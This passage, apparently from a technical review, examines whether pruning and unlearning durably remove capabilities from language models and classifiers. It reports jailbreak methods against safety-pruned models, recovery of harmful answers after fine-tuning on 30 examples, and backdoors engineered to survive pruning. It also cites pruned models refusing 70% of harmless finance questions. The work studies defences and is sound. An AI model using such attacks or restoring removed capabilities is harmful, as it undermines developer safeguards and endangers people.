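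Neither stopping point is satisfactory, because a model that has lost a fifth of its accuracy on ordinary text is badly damaged, and a 35% loss on code doesn't show that the model can no longer program. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, found that scores of this kind poorly predict whether a model can write working programs. They used several unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter model until the probability it gave to correct Perl programs had fallen to a fixed threshold. At that point, one method had reduced the model's success rate at writing working Perl programs by 8–15%, and another had reduced it by 76–93%.

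Pruning was also less selective when the two skills were more similar. Pochinkov and Schoots found that separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating code from general text. Removing exploit writing while keeping ordinary programming is closer to the harder case, because the two skills are closely related.

The results also varied between models. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the drop in performance on code and the drop on general text was 59.6 percentage points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, it was about 46 points for both. OPT was trained with dropout, unlike Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to create backups and make skills harder to separate. They now suspect that it makes neurons more specialised, but the two models differ in other ways too.

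Pruning worked better on a tendency than on a skill. Llama-2-7B wrote toxic comments 1.5% of the time on a set of test prompts. Deleting 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons reduced this rate to zero and lowered its MMLU score from 33.6% to 33.0%. Reaching zero was easy because the starting rate was low.

Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. They didn't test this by retraining the pruned models, because of the cost.

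### Collapse in specialised models

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, got a much more dramatic result on Qwen models specialised in mathematics or programming, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activity on the model's speciality with its activity on reading comprehension and casual dialogue:

selectivity = (average on speciality − average on other tasks) / standard deviation

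Then they removed the most selective neurons from every layer. The models were close to failure after losing about 5% of their feed-forward neurons, and had lost all accuracy on their speciality at about 10%. Their answers to reading and dialogue questions stayed fairly similar to the originals.

This suggests that a small share of the neurons is critical for the task, but it does not show how much of the skill was lost. The collapsed models often produced repetitive or meaningless text, and much of their knowledge may have survived, as with models that lose their super weights. The researchers also left mathematics out of the comparison for programming models, and programming out of the comparison for mathematics models, because the two skills overlap. The experiment therefore shows that casual conversation survived, but not whether related kinds of reasoning did.

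Siam and colleagues used fine-tuning to restore only the pruned models that had lost their least task-specific neurons. After losing 35% of its neurons this way, the 7-billion-parameter programming model fell from 85.4% to 43.3% on a coding test, and fine-tuning on 7,000 examples brought it back to 68.3%. They never retrained the models that had collapsed. If those models recovered equally well, the critical neurons would be replaceable.

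### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, deleted far less and had more success. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), prunes individual weights instead of neurons. They used it to target a model's ability to write a harmful answer once its refusals have failed.

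They began with 412 harmful requests and had a version of each model with its refusals disabled write the answers. The loss L on an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to write it. They then scored each weight w by

I(w) = average over the harmful answers of w · ∂L/∂w

This is the SNIP score without the absolute value. Deleting a weight changes the loss by roughly −I(w), so a negative score means the deletion would make the harmful answers less likely. A positive score means the weight was suppressing those answers, so deleting it would make the model more dangerous. Taking the absolute value, as SNIP does, would hide the difference between these two kinds of weight.

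For ordinary tasks, they scored the weights on 412 harmless instructions and did use absolute values, since they wanted to protect any weight with a strong influence in either direction. The weights to prune were

top fraction q for harmful answers − top fraction p for harmless tasks

where the minus sign means removing from one list every weight that is also on the other. They chose p and q on separate validation questions, looking for low harmfulness and little loss of accuracy on trivia.

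In Llama-3.1-8B, the weights that mattered most for harmful answers were 0.004% of the total (the value of q). The sets that were finally pruned were about 0.0005–0.001% of each model, or at most about 80,000 weights in Llama. This implies that roughly three-quarters or more of the weights that mattered most for Llama's harmful answers were also important for harmless tasks. Orgad and colleagues say the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. The other weights needed for harmful answers are also used for everything else the model writes.

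### What the pruned models lost

The researchers tested three models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on requests from a different collection. An automated grader scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for a harmful answer that was specific and useful.

The pruned models resisted many attacks very well. An attack that translated requests into other languages and added a role-playing instruction scored 0.15 to 0.34 against the intact models and at most 0.002 against the pruned ones. The pruned Llama did worse against long prompts filled with invented examples of a compliant assistant. With 256 examples, pruning lowered this attack's score from 0.43 to 0.24, but with 16 examples the attack scored slightly higher against the pruned model than against the intact one.

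Pruning considerably weakened harmful answers under the strongest attack but did not eliminate them. This attack disabled the model's refusals and started the harmful answer for it. Pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.13, but the 32-billion-parameter one still scored 0.46. When the pruned models failed to comply, they often produced incoherent text.

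Two controls show that the choice of weights mattered. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights, matched for size and location in the network, had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. Deleting the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmfulness, but less than deleting the highest-scoring ones, especially under the strongest attack.

Most general abilities survived pruning. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model. The largest loss was in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refused too often. Pruning did more damage close to its target, which the averages did not show. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject on which models also learn to refuse some requests. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models usually still answered,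 but the smaller one began with an apology 73% of the time.

A capability can depend critically on very few weights and still be spread through most of the network. Disabling refusal took changes to only five to seven consecutive layers, but no half of either Qwen model's layers was enough to reproduce the full effect of pruning on harmful answers.

### Refusal training seems to create the separation

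Harmful answers were much easier to prune from models that had already had safety training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that Orgad and colleagues achieved while trivia accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points. These figures come from validation requests in the same collection they used for scoring, so they are better than the results on new requests.

| Model | Attack starts the answer | Attack also disables refusal |
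|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | 47.5% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-trained | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to follow instructions only | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B, base model | 37.1% | Not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, after imitating example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after learning to prefer good answers to bad ones | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

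The second column of results is more informative, because pruning can lower harmfulness simply by making a model refuse more. This seems to explain most of pruning's effect on Mistral and on the version of OLMo trained only to imitate examples. After OLMo was also trained to prefer good answers to bad ones, pruning weakened its harmful answers even with refusals disabled.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates the ability to answer harmful requests in a smaller and more separable set of weights. The OLMo sequence supports this, but each stage also added other kinds of training, and they acknowledge that isolating the cause would take a controlled experiment. Refusal rates don't fully explain separability. An early OLMo version declined or gave warnings in 45% of its answers, about as often as the Qwen base models, yet pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 46%,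 compared with more than 93% for Qwen. Size also matters, since harmful answers were inseparable in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and most separable in the two largest.

If safety training does create the separation, B-TAP depends on a boundary the developer has already taught the model. That boundary follows what the model learned to refuse, which would explain the trouble with financial advice. Developers want models to use general skills, such as finding flaws in software, for legitimate customers, so these skills may have no such boundary for B-TAP to use.

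### What happened to the knowledge

B-TAP removed a way of responding but seems to have left most of the underlying knowledge. The best evidence is how well the pruning transferred between subjects. When the researchers chose which weights to prune using only requests for malware, with overlapping requests excluded, the pruned models also wrote much less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. Writing malware and writing hate speech draw on almost none of the same facts, so weights that support both are more likely to help the model comply with harmful requests than to store the facts in its answers.

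The pruned models could also still explain why a request was dangerous. Llama's explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6 before pruning, and the smaller Qwen model's scored 3.9, down from 5.0. The researchers had to write the start of each answer, because the models otherwise refused nearly all such questions. Llama still recognised harmful requests, but it also flagged 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%.

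Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples then restored much of their ability to give harmful answers. Thirty examples can't teach a model the chemistry or programming it would need for a wide range of new requests, so the knowledge must have survived the pruning.

Recovery was incomplete, which the automated grader's scores only partly showed. A second grader rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, and gave the unpruned models a median of 9 out of 10 after the same fine-tuning. The pruned models scored lower, with more answers between 1 and 4. For example, when asked to design a tool for generating fake reviews, an unpruned model wrote a specification, and a pruned one gave the tool a name and a one-sentence description. The automated grader scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81. Pruning therefore made the capability somewhat harder to recover, but nobody tried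 fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, which would still be a very small number.

A related experiment suggests that more training would close the gap. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP to delete weights associated with the bad advice before the fine-tuning. The pruned models then misbehaved less on unrelated subjects. But after 5,000 training examples they had learned to give the bad advice just as well as unpruned models did, even on the examples used to choose the weights, evidently by using other weights.

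### Facts are harder to separate

Orgad and colleagues also tried B-TAP on factual knowledge. They scored weights using answers to 1,000 trivia questions and pruned at many levels of sparsity. This time, no setting sharply reduced trivia accuracy while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact. As trivia accuracy dropped, the ability to write harmful answers dropped roughly in proportion.

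The trivia result is a warning about removing hazardous knowledge, but it isn't a direct test, because trivia covers every subject and a developer would target one. A model that has forgotten facts in general should also get worse at writing harmful answers, since those answers contain facts.

Proud and Fram tried narrower targets and also struggled. One method divided a small model's weights into components and deleted those linked to particular film directors. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell from 90% to between 66% and 70% before the deletions began to damage facts about other films. In an even smaller model with 67 million parameters, they looked for components whose deletion would remove any of 34 general facts. Weak deletions left the facts in place, and strong ones damaged neighbouring facts or the model's handling of general text. They sometimes found exactly the same components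 for different facts, so no choice of deletions could separate those facts. Larger models may separate facts better, as they seem to with harmful answers.

Deleting weights failed in these cases, but other ways of changing them may be more precise. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) report that a method that adjusts weights instead of deleting them removes hazardous facts much more selectively and durably.

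### Pruning memorised text

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, which can expose private or copyrighted text. Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, tested whether ordinary magnitude pruning reduces this. They gave Pythia models the beginnings of 5,000 training passages and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

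The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, did so for 2.2% of passages. Pruning the smallest weights throughout the model, at sparsities of 35% and 45%, reduced this to an average of 1.4%, and perplexity rose from 7.42 to 8.20. Pruning only the attention layers reduced it to 0.8%, but perplexity rose to 10.79. We would expect removing more memorised text to do more damage to everything else, because the method selects weights without using the text it is supposed to remove.

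The measurements are also unreliable. The same unpruned 410-million-parameter model reproduced about 1.5% of passages in one set of tests and 0.5% in another. Some differences between pruning methods are smaller than this gap.

Exact repetition is unusually easy to disrupt. A single wrong word ends a match, so a slightly damaged model can stop reciting a passage and still paraphrase it. Preventing recitation may be enough to protect copyrighted prose, but it would do little to stop a model from explaining a dangerous procedure, because the explanation doesn't depend on exact wording. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether further training brings the passages back.

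### Hidden triggers

Researchers tried to prune unwanted behaviour out of image and speech classifiers before they tried it on language models. One such behaviour is a backdoor, which someone secretly trains into a network and which appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a face-recognition system might work normally except that it identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person.

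Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, observed that backdoor triggers often activate neurons that are idle on normal inputs. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can run the network on clean data, find the idle neurons and delete them, stopping when normal accuracy starts to fall. In three networks, the backdoors stopped working reliably only after the researchers deleted 68–82% of the neurons in one late layer, and normal accuracy had barely changed by then.

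Retraining on clean data didn't work well without pruning. An idle neuron outputs zero on clean inputs, so its gradient is zero and retraining doesn't change its weights. Fine-pruning, which combines pruning and retraining, was the most reliable. The table shows how often each trigger worked.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
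| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

An adversary who expects pruning is harder to defeat, because a backdoor doesn't have to use idle neurons. Liu and colleagues showed that training can put the backdoor on the same neurons that handle normal inputs. It then survives the deletion of idle neurons, and deleting the active ones also destroys normal performance. In the face-recognition network, accuracy on normal inputs had fallen below 23% before the backdoor began to fail.

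Retraining helped here because clean data activates the shared neurons, so training on it changes them. Fine-pruning reduced the success rate of this kind of backdoor to 0% in the face and speech networks and 37% in the traffic-sign network. But Liu and colleagues could not rule out a backdoor that survives both steps, and *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) later described one that fine-pruning failed to remove without a greater loss of normal accuracy.

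A dangerous capability in a language model resembles the kind of backdoor that is harder to prune, even when no adversary planned it. Ordinary training puts hazardous and harmless knowledge on many of the same neurons, so there may be no idle neurons to delete. The defender of a classifier retrains last, on clean data, and can overwrite what the adversary left behind, but someone who wants a dangerous capability back can retrain an open-weight model after the defender has finished.

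### How the cases score

On the tests of suppression, selectivity and durability, no case does well on all three.

| What researchers pruned | Suppression | Selectivity | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (Pochinkov and Schoots) | Partial | Poor at strong settings | Untested |
| Mathematics or programming (Siam and colleagues) | Strong on direct questions | Good for distant tasks, untested for close ones | Untested |
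| Harmful answers (Orgad and colleagues) | Strong against many attacks, partial against the hardest | Good in general, poor for some neighbouring subjects | Weak: 30 examples restored much of the behaviour |
| Memorised text (Gupta and colleagues) | Partial | Poor where suppression was greatest | Untested |
| Backdoors (Liu and colleagues) | Strong in two of three networks | Strong | Untested |

The most serious gap is whether the removal lasts. Nothing keeps a deleted weight at zero once someone else trains the model, and only Orgad and colleagues tried to train the removed behaviour back in. The closest evidence for a technical skill is from Proud and Fram, who used an unlearning method to remove at least half of a model's ability to write working Perl. When they changed only one layer, they succeeded in all five runs while staying within their limits on damage to Python, Bash and general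 text. In each run, training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability.

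## Why do removed abilities come back with a little training?

Hinton and Sejnowski (1986), in *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines*, trained a small network to associate written words with their meanings. They damaged the network, then retrained it on most of the associations. Its performance on the ones they left out improved too. The retrained associations couldn't have supplied the missing ones, because the spelling and meaning of one word are almost no help in predicting the meaning of another. Some trace of the missing associations must have survived the damage, and retraining on other words made it usable again.

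This suggests that a dangerous capability might return after removal even if nobody trains the model on it.

### Free-lunch learning

Two decades later, Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that this kind of recovery should be expected whenever a simple network stores many associations in the same weights. Earlier simulations had usually found a small recovery that soon faded, but Stone and Jupp showed that it can last. Some experiments, though not all, have found a similar effect in people. When volunteers who had partly forgotten the layout of a scrambled keyboard relearned some of the letters, their memory for the other letters improved.

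A network with two weights shows how this works. Its output is the weighted sum of its two inputs, and it has perfectly learned two associations, with inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Damage then moves each weight up or down by 1, with all four combinations equally likely. Retraining on the first association corrects the first weight but doesn't change the second, because that association's second input is zero. The table shows the squared error on the second association, which the network was not retrained on.

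| Damage to the two weights | Error before retraining | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Both up or both down | 1.96 | 0.64 |
| One up and one down | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Retraining helps in half of the cases and hurts in the other half, but the gains are larger than the losses. In the second row, the errors in the two weights had nearly cancelled out, so correcting one left the other with nothing to offset it.

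The general proof follows the same steps. The network has n weights, w, and its output for an input x is w · x. It has learned its associations perfectly, and then random damage adds v to the weights. Its output for x is now wrong by v · x, so the squared error is (v · x)². If x and v point in random directions, the average error is

E(v · x)² = E‖x‖² · E‖v‖² / n

where E means the average and ‖ ‖ the length of a list of numbers.

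Next, someone retrains the network on n₂ of the associations. Each training step adds multiples of the practised inputs to the weights, so training can change only the part of v that lies in the span of those inputs, meaning the part that some combination of them can produce. Training stops when the practised associations are correct, and by then it has removed that part entirely. The n₂ inputs span n₂ of the n possible dimensions, so on average they account for a share n₂/n of the squared length of v. The average error on each unpractised association therefore falls by

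(n₂/n) · E‖x‖² · E‖v‖² / n = (n₂/n²) · E‖x‖² · E‖v‖²

Stone and Jupp choose units in which E‖x‖² = n and ‖v‖ = 1. The error before retraining is then 1, and the gain is n₂/n. In a network with 100 weights that has learned 100 associations, relearning 90 of them reduces the error on each of the other ten by 0.90 on average. With 1,000 weights and the same 90 associations, the reduction is only 0.09, because most of the damage lies outside the space spanned by the practised inputs.

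Stone and Jupp concluded from these numbers that a pruned network should show more of this free recovery than one with weights to spare, because deleting redundant weights makes n smaller. Removing a capability may therefore work less well in a network with few spare weights, because training on permitted skills does more to restore the forbidden one.

The proof also shows that relearning some associations is always more likely to help the unpractised ones than to hurt them. With two weights and random associations, it helps 68% of the time. This probability approaches 100% as the network grows, provided that the numbers of practised and unpractised associations grow with it. With 100 weights and 50 associations of each kind, it is at least 90%.

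Learning new associations helps less on average than relearning old ones. Both remove the damage in the directions they change, but relearning restores the old values, while new learning sets values that fit the new associations.

### Random damage and deliberate removal

The theorem assumes that the network is linear, that it has at least as many weights as associations, and that the damage is equally likely to point in any direction. Language models aren't linear, although a linear approximation is often reasonable for small changes to the weights. The assumption about damage is harder to defend, because anyone who removes a capability is trying to damage the network in a particular direction.

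The formula predicts almost no recovery when applied directly to a language model. But Orgad and colleagues used 30 examples to restore much of a pruned model's ability to write harmful answers. Counting every word in those answers as a separate association gives perhaps 10,000 associations in a model with 8 billion weights, so n₂/n is about one in a million. Random damage to a linear network can't explain this recovery.

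Deliberate removal may be easier to undo because it isn't random. Suppose that every dangerous example has an input of the form (u + eᵢ)/√2, where u is a direction common to all of them, eᵢ is private to one example, and all these directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Someone suppresses the capability by pushing the weights one unit along u. Every dangerous example now has an error of 1/2. The same projection argument shows that after retraining on k examples, the error on each of the others is

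1 / (2(k + 1)²)

Training on one example reduces the error on all the others by three-quarters, and training on nine reduces it by 99%. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so a model with a trillion weights would recover as easily as one with a thousand.

If the removal instead scrambles the private directions, pushing some examples' outputs up and others down at random, retraining on some examples does not help the others on average, and each one has to be taught again. A real model is much more complicated, but this suggests why the type of removal matters. Disabling a general tendency to answer harmful requests changes something that all the examples share. Destroying separate facts about separate pathogens would be much harder to reverse with a handful of examples, but it may not be possible to destroy them without destroying other facts as well.

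### Randomly pruned image classifiers

Image classifiers recover well from random pruning if they get enough retraining. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) deleted filters from VGG-16, an image classifier that was 69% accurate before pruning. They chose the filters at random or by one of several scores, such as the total size of a filter's weights or the size of its gradient. They pruned one layer at a time with some retraining after each, then retrained the whole network on a tenth of the original photographs. The table shows the network's final accuracy.

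| Filters deleted from each layer | Chosen at random | Smallest weights | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| 50% | 56.9% | 59.3% | 54.3% |
| 75% | 41.5% | 43.6% | 37.9% |

Random deletion did better than most of the scores, and the only score that beat it at every level was the one that deleted the smallest weights. When the researchers deleted half the filters and retrained on all the photographs, accuracy was 67.0% with random deletion and 67.6% with the best score. In ResNet-50, random deletion was slightly better than deleting the smallest weights.

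Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery to the network's plasticity, its ability to adapt to damage, because the recovery hardly depended on which filters they deleted. Whichever way they chose the filters, accuracy peaked after about two passes through the smaller set of photographs. This was fast only by ImageNet standards, since that set still contained about 130,000 labelled images. Plasticity also has limits, since no method brought VGG-16 close to its original accuracy after it had lost three-quarters of its filters, at least with a tenth of the data.

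In an experiment closer to capability removal, they tried to specialise VGG-16 in 52 of its thousand categories by keeping the filters with the largest gradients on those categories. After they deleted half the filters and retrained on the 52 categories, accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 82.0% when they chose the filters at random. Either the 52 categories had no filters of their own or the gradients didn't identify them. Michaud and colleagues later got a similar result when they specialised a language model in Python.

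### Where a deleted concept goes

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned three small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. To estimate each neuron's importance, they measured how differently it responded to place names and other words. They then deleted the top-ranked half of each model's neurons and looked for where the lost function reappeared.

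The clearest result came from DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters. Its F1 score, which combines how many names it finds with how many of its answers are correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. The score returned to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

Before pruning, 22% of the DistilBERT neurons most responsive to place names were in the last layer, more than in any other layer. After pruning and retraining, the last layer held 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was two layers earlier. DistilGPT2 showed a similar pattern, while in GPT-2 these neurons ended up spread more evenly. Pruning itself may explain some of this shift, because the neurons it left in the last layers were the ones least responsive to place names.

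The neurons that took over had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in DistilBERT at first responded most strongly to an odd mix of words, including "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining, its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". By the eighth pass, "Bronze" had returned to the list, so the neuron now served both its old function and the new one. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons are primed to relearn a deleted concept, though they caution that the relationship is loose. If they are right, retraining mixes functions within neurons further, and a second attempt to prune the concept would harm other functions more than the first did.

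The experiment is weaker evidence about selective removal than its title suggests. Deleting half of the model's neurons did very heavy damage, and the damage wasn't selective. DistilBERT's F1 score fell by 95% on place names and by 96% on names of all kinds.

The random-pruning control raises a further doubt. The researchers ran it only on DistilGPT2, which was much worse at the task to begin with.

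| DistilGPT2's F1 score | Neurons for place names deleted | Random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes of retraining | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes of retraining | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Deleting random neurons did far more harm than deleting the neurons ranked most important. Lo and colleagues present this as expected, arguing that random neurons don't hold a coherent concept. But if the ranking had found the neurons the task depends on, deleting those should have done more harm. The ranking is based on activity, as are Pochinkov and Schoots's scores, and activity is only a rough guide to saliency.

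Recovery was also faster after the targeted deletion, but the model had much less to recover from. Its final score of 0.507 was well above its score before pruning, so it had not finished learning the task by then, and some of its apparent recovery is ordinary learning.

### Drift or reversal

Retraining could restore a removed ability in two ways. If the removal was shallow, almost any disturbance of the weights might bring the ability back. Or training might reverse the weight changes that removed it. These two explanations are hard to tell apart in a language model, because nobody can identify a skill by inspecting the weights.

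*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used networks small enough that their weights could be read directly. A typical network had 16 on/off inputs in four groups of four, and its output had to switch on whenever all four inputs in any group were on. After training, each group was visible as a set of large positive weights leading to the neurons that detected it.

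The researchers tested three ways of removing one group. In the first, they trained the network to increase its loss on examples of that group. In the second, they fine-tuned a copy to detect the group more strongly, then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. In the third, a form of distillation, they trained a new network from random weights to imitate the original on data that left the group out. They adjusted each method until the network stopped detecting the group but still detected the others. Then they fine-tuned the network for up to 60 rounds and recorded how many it took to detect the removed group 80% of the time.

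| Method of removal | Retrained on the removed group | Retrained on all groups | Retrained on the other groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in reverse | 7 rounds | 9 rounds | 37 rounds, but 54% never recovered |
| Subtracting a learned change | 10 rounds | 10 rounds | 14 rounds, but 17% never recovered |
| Distilling a new network | 17 rounds | Never | Never |

The last column shows free-lunch learning after a deliberate removal. The ability often returned even though the retraining data contained no examples of it. Recovery was more reliable when the groups shared some inputs. When they did, training on the other groups restored the ability in every network edited by subtraction, typically within 6 rounds.

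The first two methods had barely changed the network. The cosine distance between two sets of weights is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. The distance between the original and edited weights for the removed group was never more than 0.02 with these methods, but about 1 in the distilled network. A large change isn't enough by itself to make removal last, though. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues from experiments on language models that resistance to relearning depends on which weights an edit moves as well as how far it moves them.

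To separate drift from reversal, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in the weights. One, d₀, led from the edited network back to the original. The other, d_f, was the change that retraining actually made. They calculated

parallel fraction = length of the part of d_f that lies along d₀ / length of d_f

After removal by subtraction, retraining moved the removed groups' weights almost exactly along the line of the edit. Their average alignment with that line was between 0.97 and 1.00, while random drift would give about 0.4 for groups of four inputs and 0.3 for groups of eight.

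This is good evidence against random drift, but weaker evidence that the network was returning to a stored memory. The fraction was also close to 1 for groups that nobody had removed, so retraining seems to have undone the whole edit, including its side effects. Symmetry may also explain part of the result, because the four inputs in a group play identical roles. Any training is therefore likely to raise or lower their weights together, and two such changes are parallel whatever caused them. The measure also doesn't distinguish reversing the edit from continuing it, although the return of the ability suggests that retraining reversed it.

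The recovery times count correct detections but not false alarms, so a network trained only on examples where it should switch on could count as recovered just by switching on too readily. This might be why the distilled network recovered when trained on the removed group alone but never when trained on all the groups.

### The never-learned control

A recovery time means little without the comparison in the durability test, a model that never had the skill. Psychologists have long measured memory in a similar way, by how much less practice someone needs the second time. The same measure works for a model:

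savings = 1 − (training needed to restore the skill) / (training needed to teach it to a model that never had it)

Savings are close to 1 if the removal was shallow and 0 if it left nothing useful behind.

The control should have everything the edited model has except the skill and its traces. A network with random weights is usually the wrong control for a language model, because it would have to learn the language before the skill, and almost any removal would look shallow by comparison.

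DistilBERT's recovery looks less impressive by this standard. The model had never done the task before Lo and colleagues fine-tuned it, and it reached 0.937 in three passes through the data. The pruned model needed two passes to reach 0.915, so relearning wasn't obviously faster than learning. But it had lost half its neurons, which must have slowed it down. A fair control would delete the same neurons before the model was first fine-tuned on the task, then measure how long it took to learn.

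The distilled networks of Kodama and colleagues are a rough control, since they had not been trained on the removed group. They needed 17 rounds of training on that group's examples, while the edited networks needed 7 and 10, or about 59% and 41% fewer.

A network can quickly learn to do something it was supposed to forget even if it retains no knowledge of it. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, refitting only the last layer on all ten digits. After refitting, the original network, before any unlearning, recognised the digit to be forgotten 97.5% of the time. Networks trained from scratch without that digit reached 95.3%, so features that distinguish the other nine digits are evidently good enough to recognise a tenth. Networks treated with two approximate unlearning methods scored 97.7% and 96.8%. The test therefore barely distinguished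 networks that had kept their knowledge of the digit from networks that never had it.

A second test separated the two kinds of network better. The researchers fitted a single linear map from each network's internal features to those of the original network, then measured accuracy on the forgotten digit. Networks never trained on that digit averaged 58.6%, while the two unlearned networks scored 84.1% and 93.3%. Comparing a network's internal features with those of a proper control can therefore reveal traces of a removed ability that a relearning test misses.

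Even slow relearning does not prove that an ability was deleted, because a suppressed ability can take longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned to generate sequences from rules arranged in levels, and fine-tuning then suppressed some of the rules. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the suppressed rules. Rules at the lowest level were so easy that a network starting from random weights learned them in a few steps. Relearning them took longer because the fine-tuned network first had to undo the suppression.

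Zhou (2026) made the most careful comparison in a language model, in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, using 576 invented facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version of the model learned a fact. A second saw the same names, answers and sentence patterns equally often but never the fact itself. A third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All three then trained on about 3,000 other new facts, which partly overwrote the first ones, and Zhou measured how quickly each version then learned the right answer.

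The version that had learned the fact improved faster in all three repetitions. The version that had learned a wrong answer showed no advantage over the second version, so practice with the question alone didn't explain the difference. But having learned the fact before saved only about 18% of the updates that a new fact needed. The first version also hadn't fully forgotten the fact, since it still gave the right answer a somewhat higher probability before relearning began. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

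A single fact takes so few updates to learn that there isn't much to save, so an 18% saving is consistent with the rapid recoveries elsewhere. In Proud and Fram's experiment, eight examples restored at least half of a model's lost Perl ability. Eight examples could hardly have taught that much Perl to a model with no knowledge of it, although knowledge of other programming languages would help. The control matters most when the retraining data is large enough to teach the skill by itself. A model that becomes good at hacking after fine-tuning on thousands of software exploits may have recovered an old ability or used its general coding skill to learn a new one.

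A control can also help researchers locate the trace. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that had switched from one language to another, like children adopted abroad. The researchers swapped layers between these models and models without early exposure to the first language, then tested which combinations kept the advantage in relearning it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) similarly compares each edited model in language-model unlearning with one retrained without the forget set.

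### Damage that retraining doesn't repair

Some pruned language models recover only partly. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *PASER*, pruned several models and retrained them on a small set of about 10,000 instructions with example answers, chosen to target the abilities that had suffered most. They made two passes through the set and trained small add-on matrices instead of the models' own weights. The table shows average scores on seven common-sense tests after structured pruning with LLM-Pruner.

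| Model | Share pruned | Intact | Pruned | Retrained | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 25% | 70.14 | 63.45 | 69.83 | 95% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 50% | 71.72 | 61.14 | 69.62 | 80% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 25% | 62.91 | 57.78 | 61.10 | 65% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 50% | 67.25 | 57.59 | 63.75 | 64% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50% | 64.78 | 48.86 | 57.62 | 55% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 25% | 64.19 | 56.33 | 59.70 | 43% |

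Baichuan2-7B regained less than half of its lost ability, although pruning had removed only a quarter of its structure. He and colleagues suggest that its attention heads are more specialised and have fewer backups, so pruning destroyed some functions completely. They think retraining can strengthen a weakened ability but can't rebuild one whose supporting structure is gone. If so, a developer could keep a capability from returning by deleting whole structures it depends on.

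The pruning method also made a large difference. When He and colleagues pruned LLaMA2-7B with another structured method, SliceGPT, its score fell further, to 54.27, but retraining raised it to 64.31, above the intact model's score. The size of the initial drop is therefore a poor predictor of how lasting the damage is.

More data also repaired damage that had looked permanent. In the table, LLaMA2-7B regained 65% of what it had lost, but when He and colleagues trained the same pruned model on about 100,000 examples selected from a larger collection, it scored 63.79, higher than the intact model. Badly chosen data can make the damage worse. Training on all 52,000 examples in the smaller collection, without selection, reduced the pruned model's score from 57.78 to 35.64.

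He and colleagues didn't report results with the larger collection for Baichuan2-7B, and they didn't retrain all of its weights, so its score of 59.70 is a lower bound on what retraining could restore. Finding out whether any of the damage is permanent would take much more training and a comparison with an equally small model that was never pruned.

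## Do unlearning methods delete knowledge or hide it?

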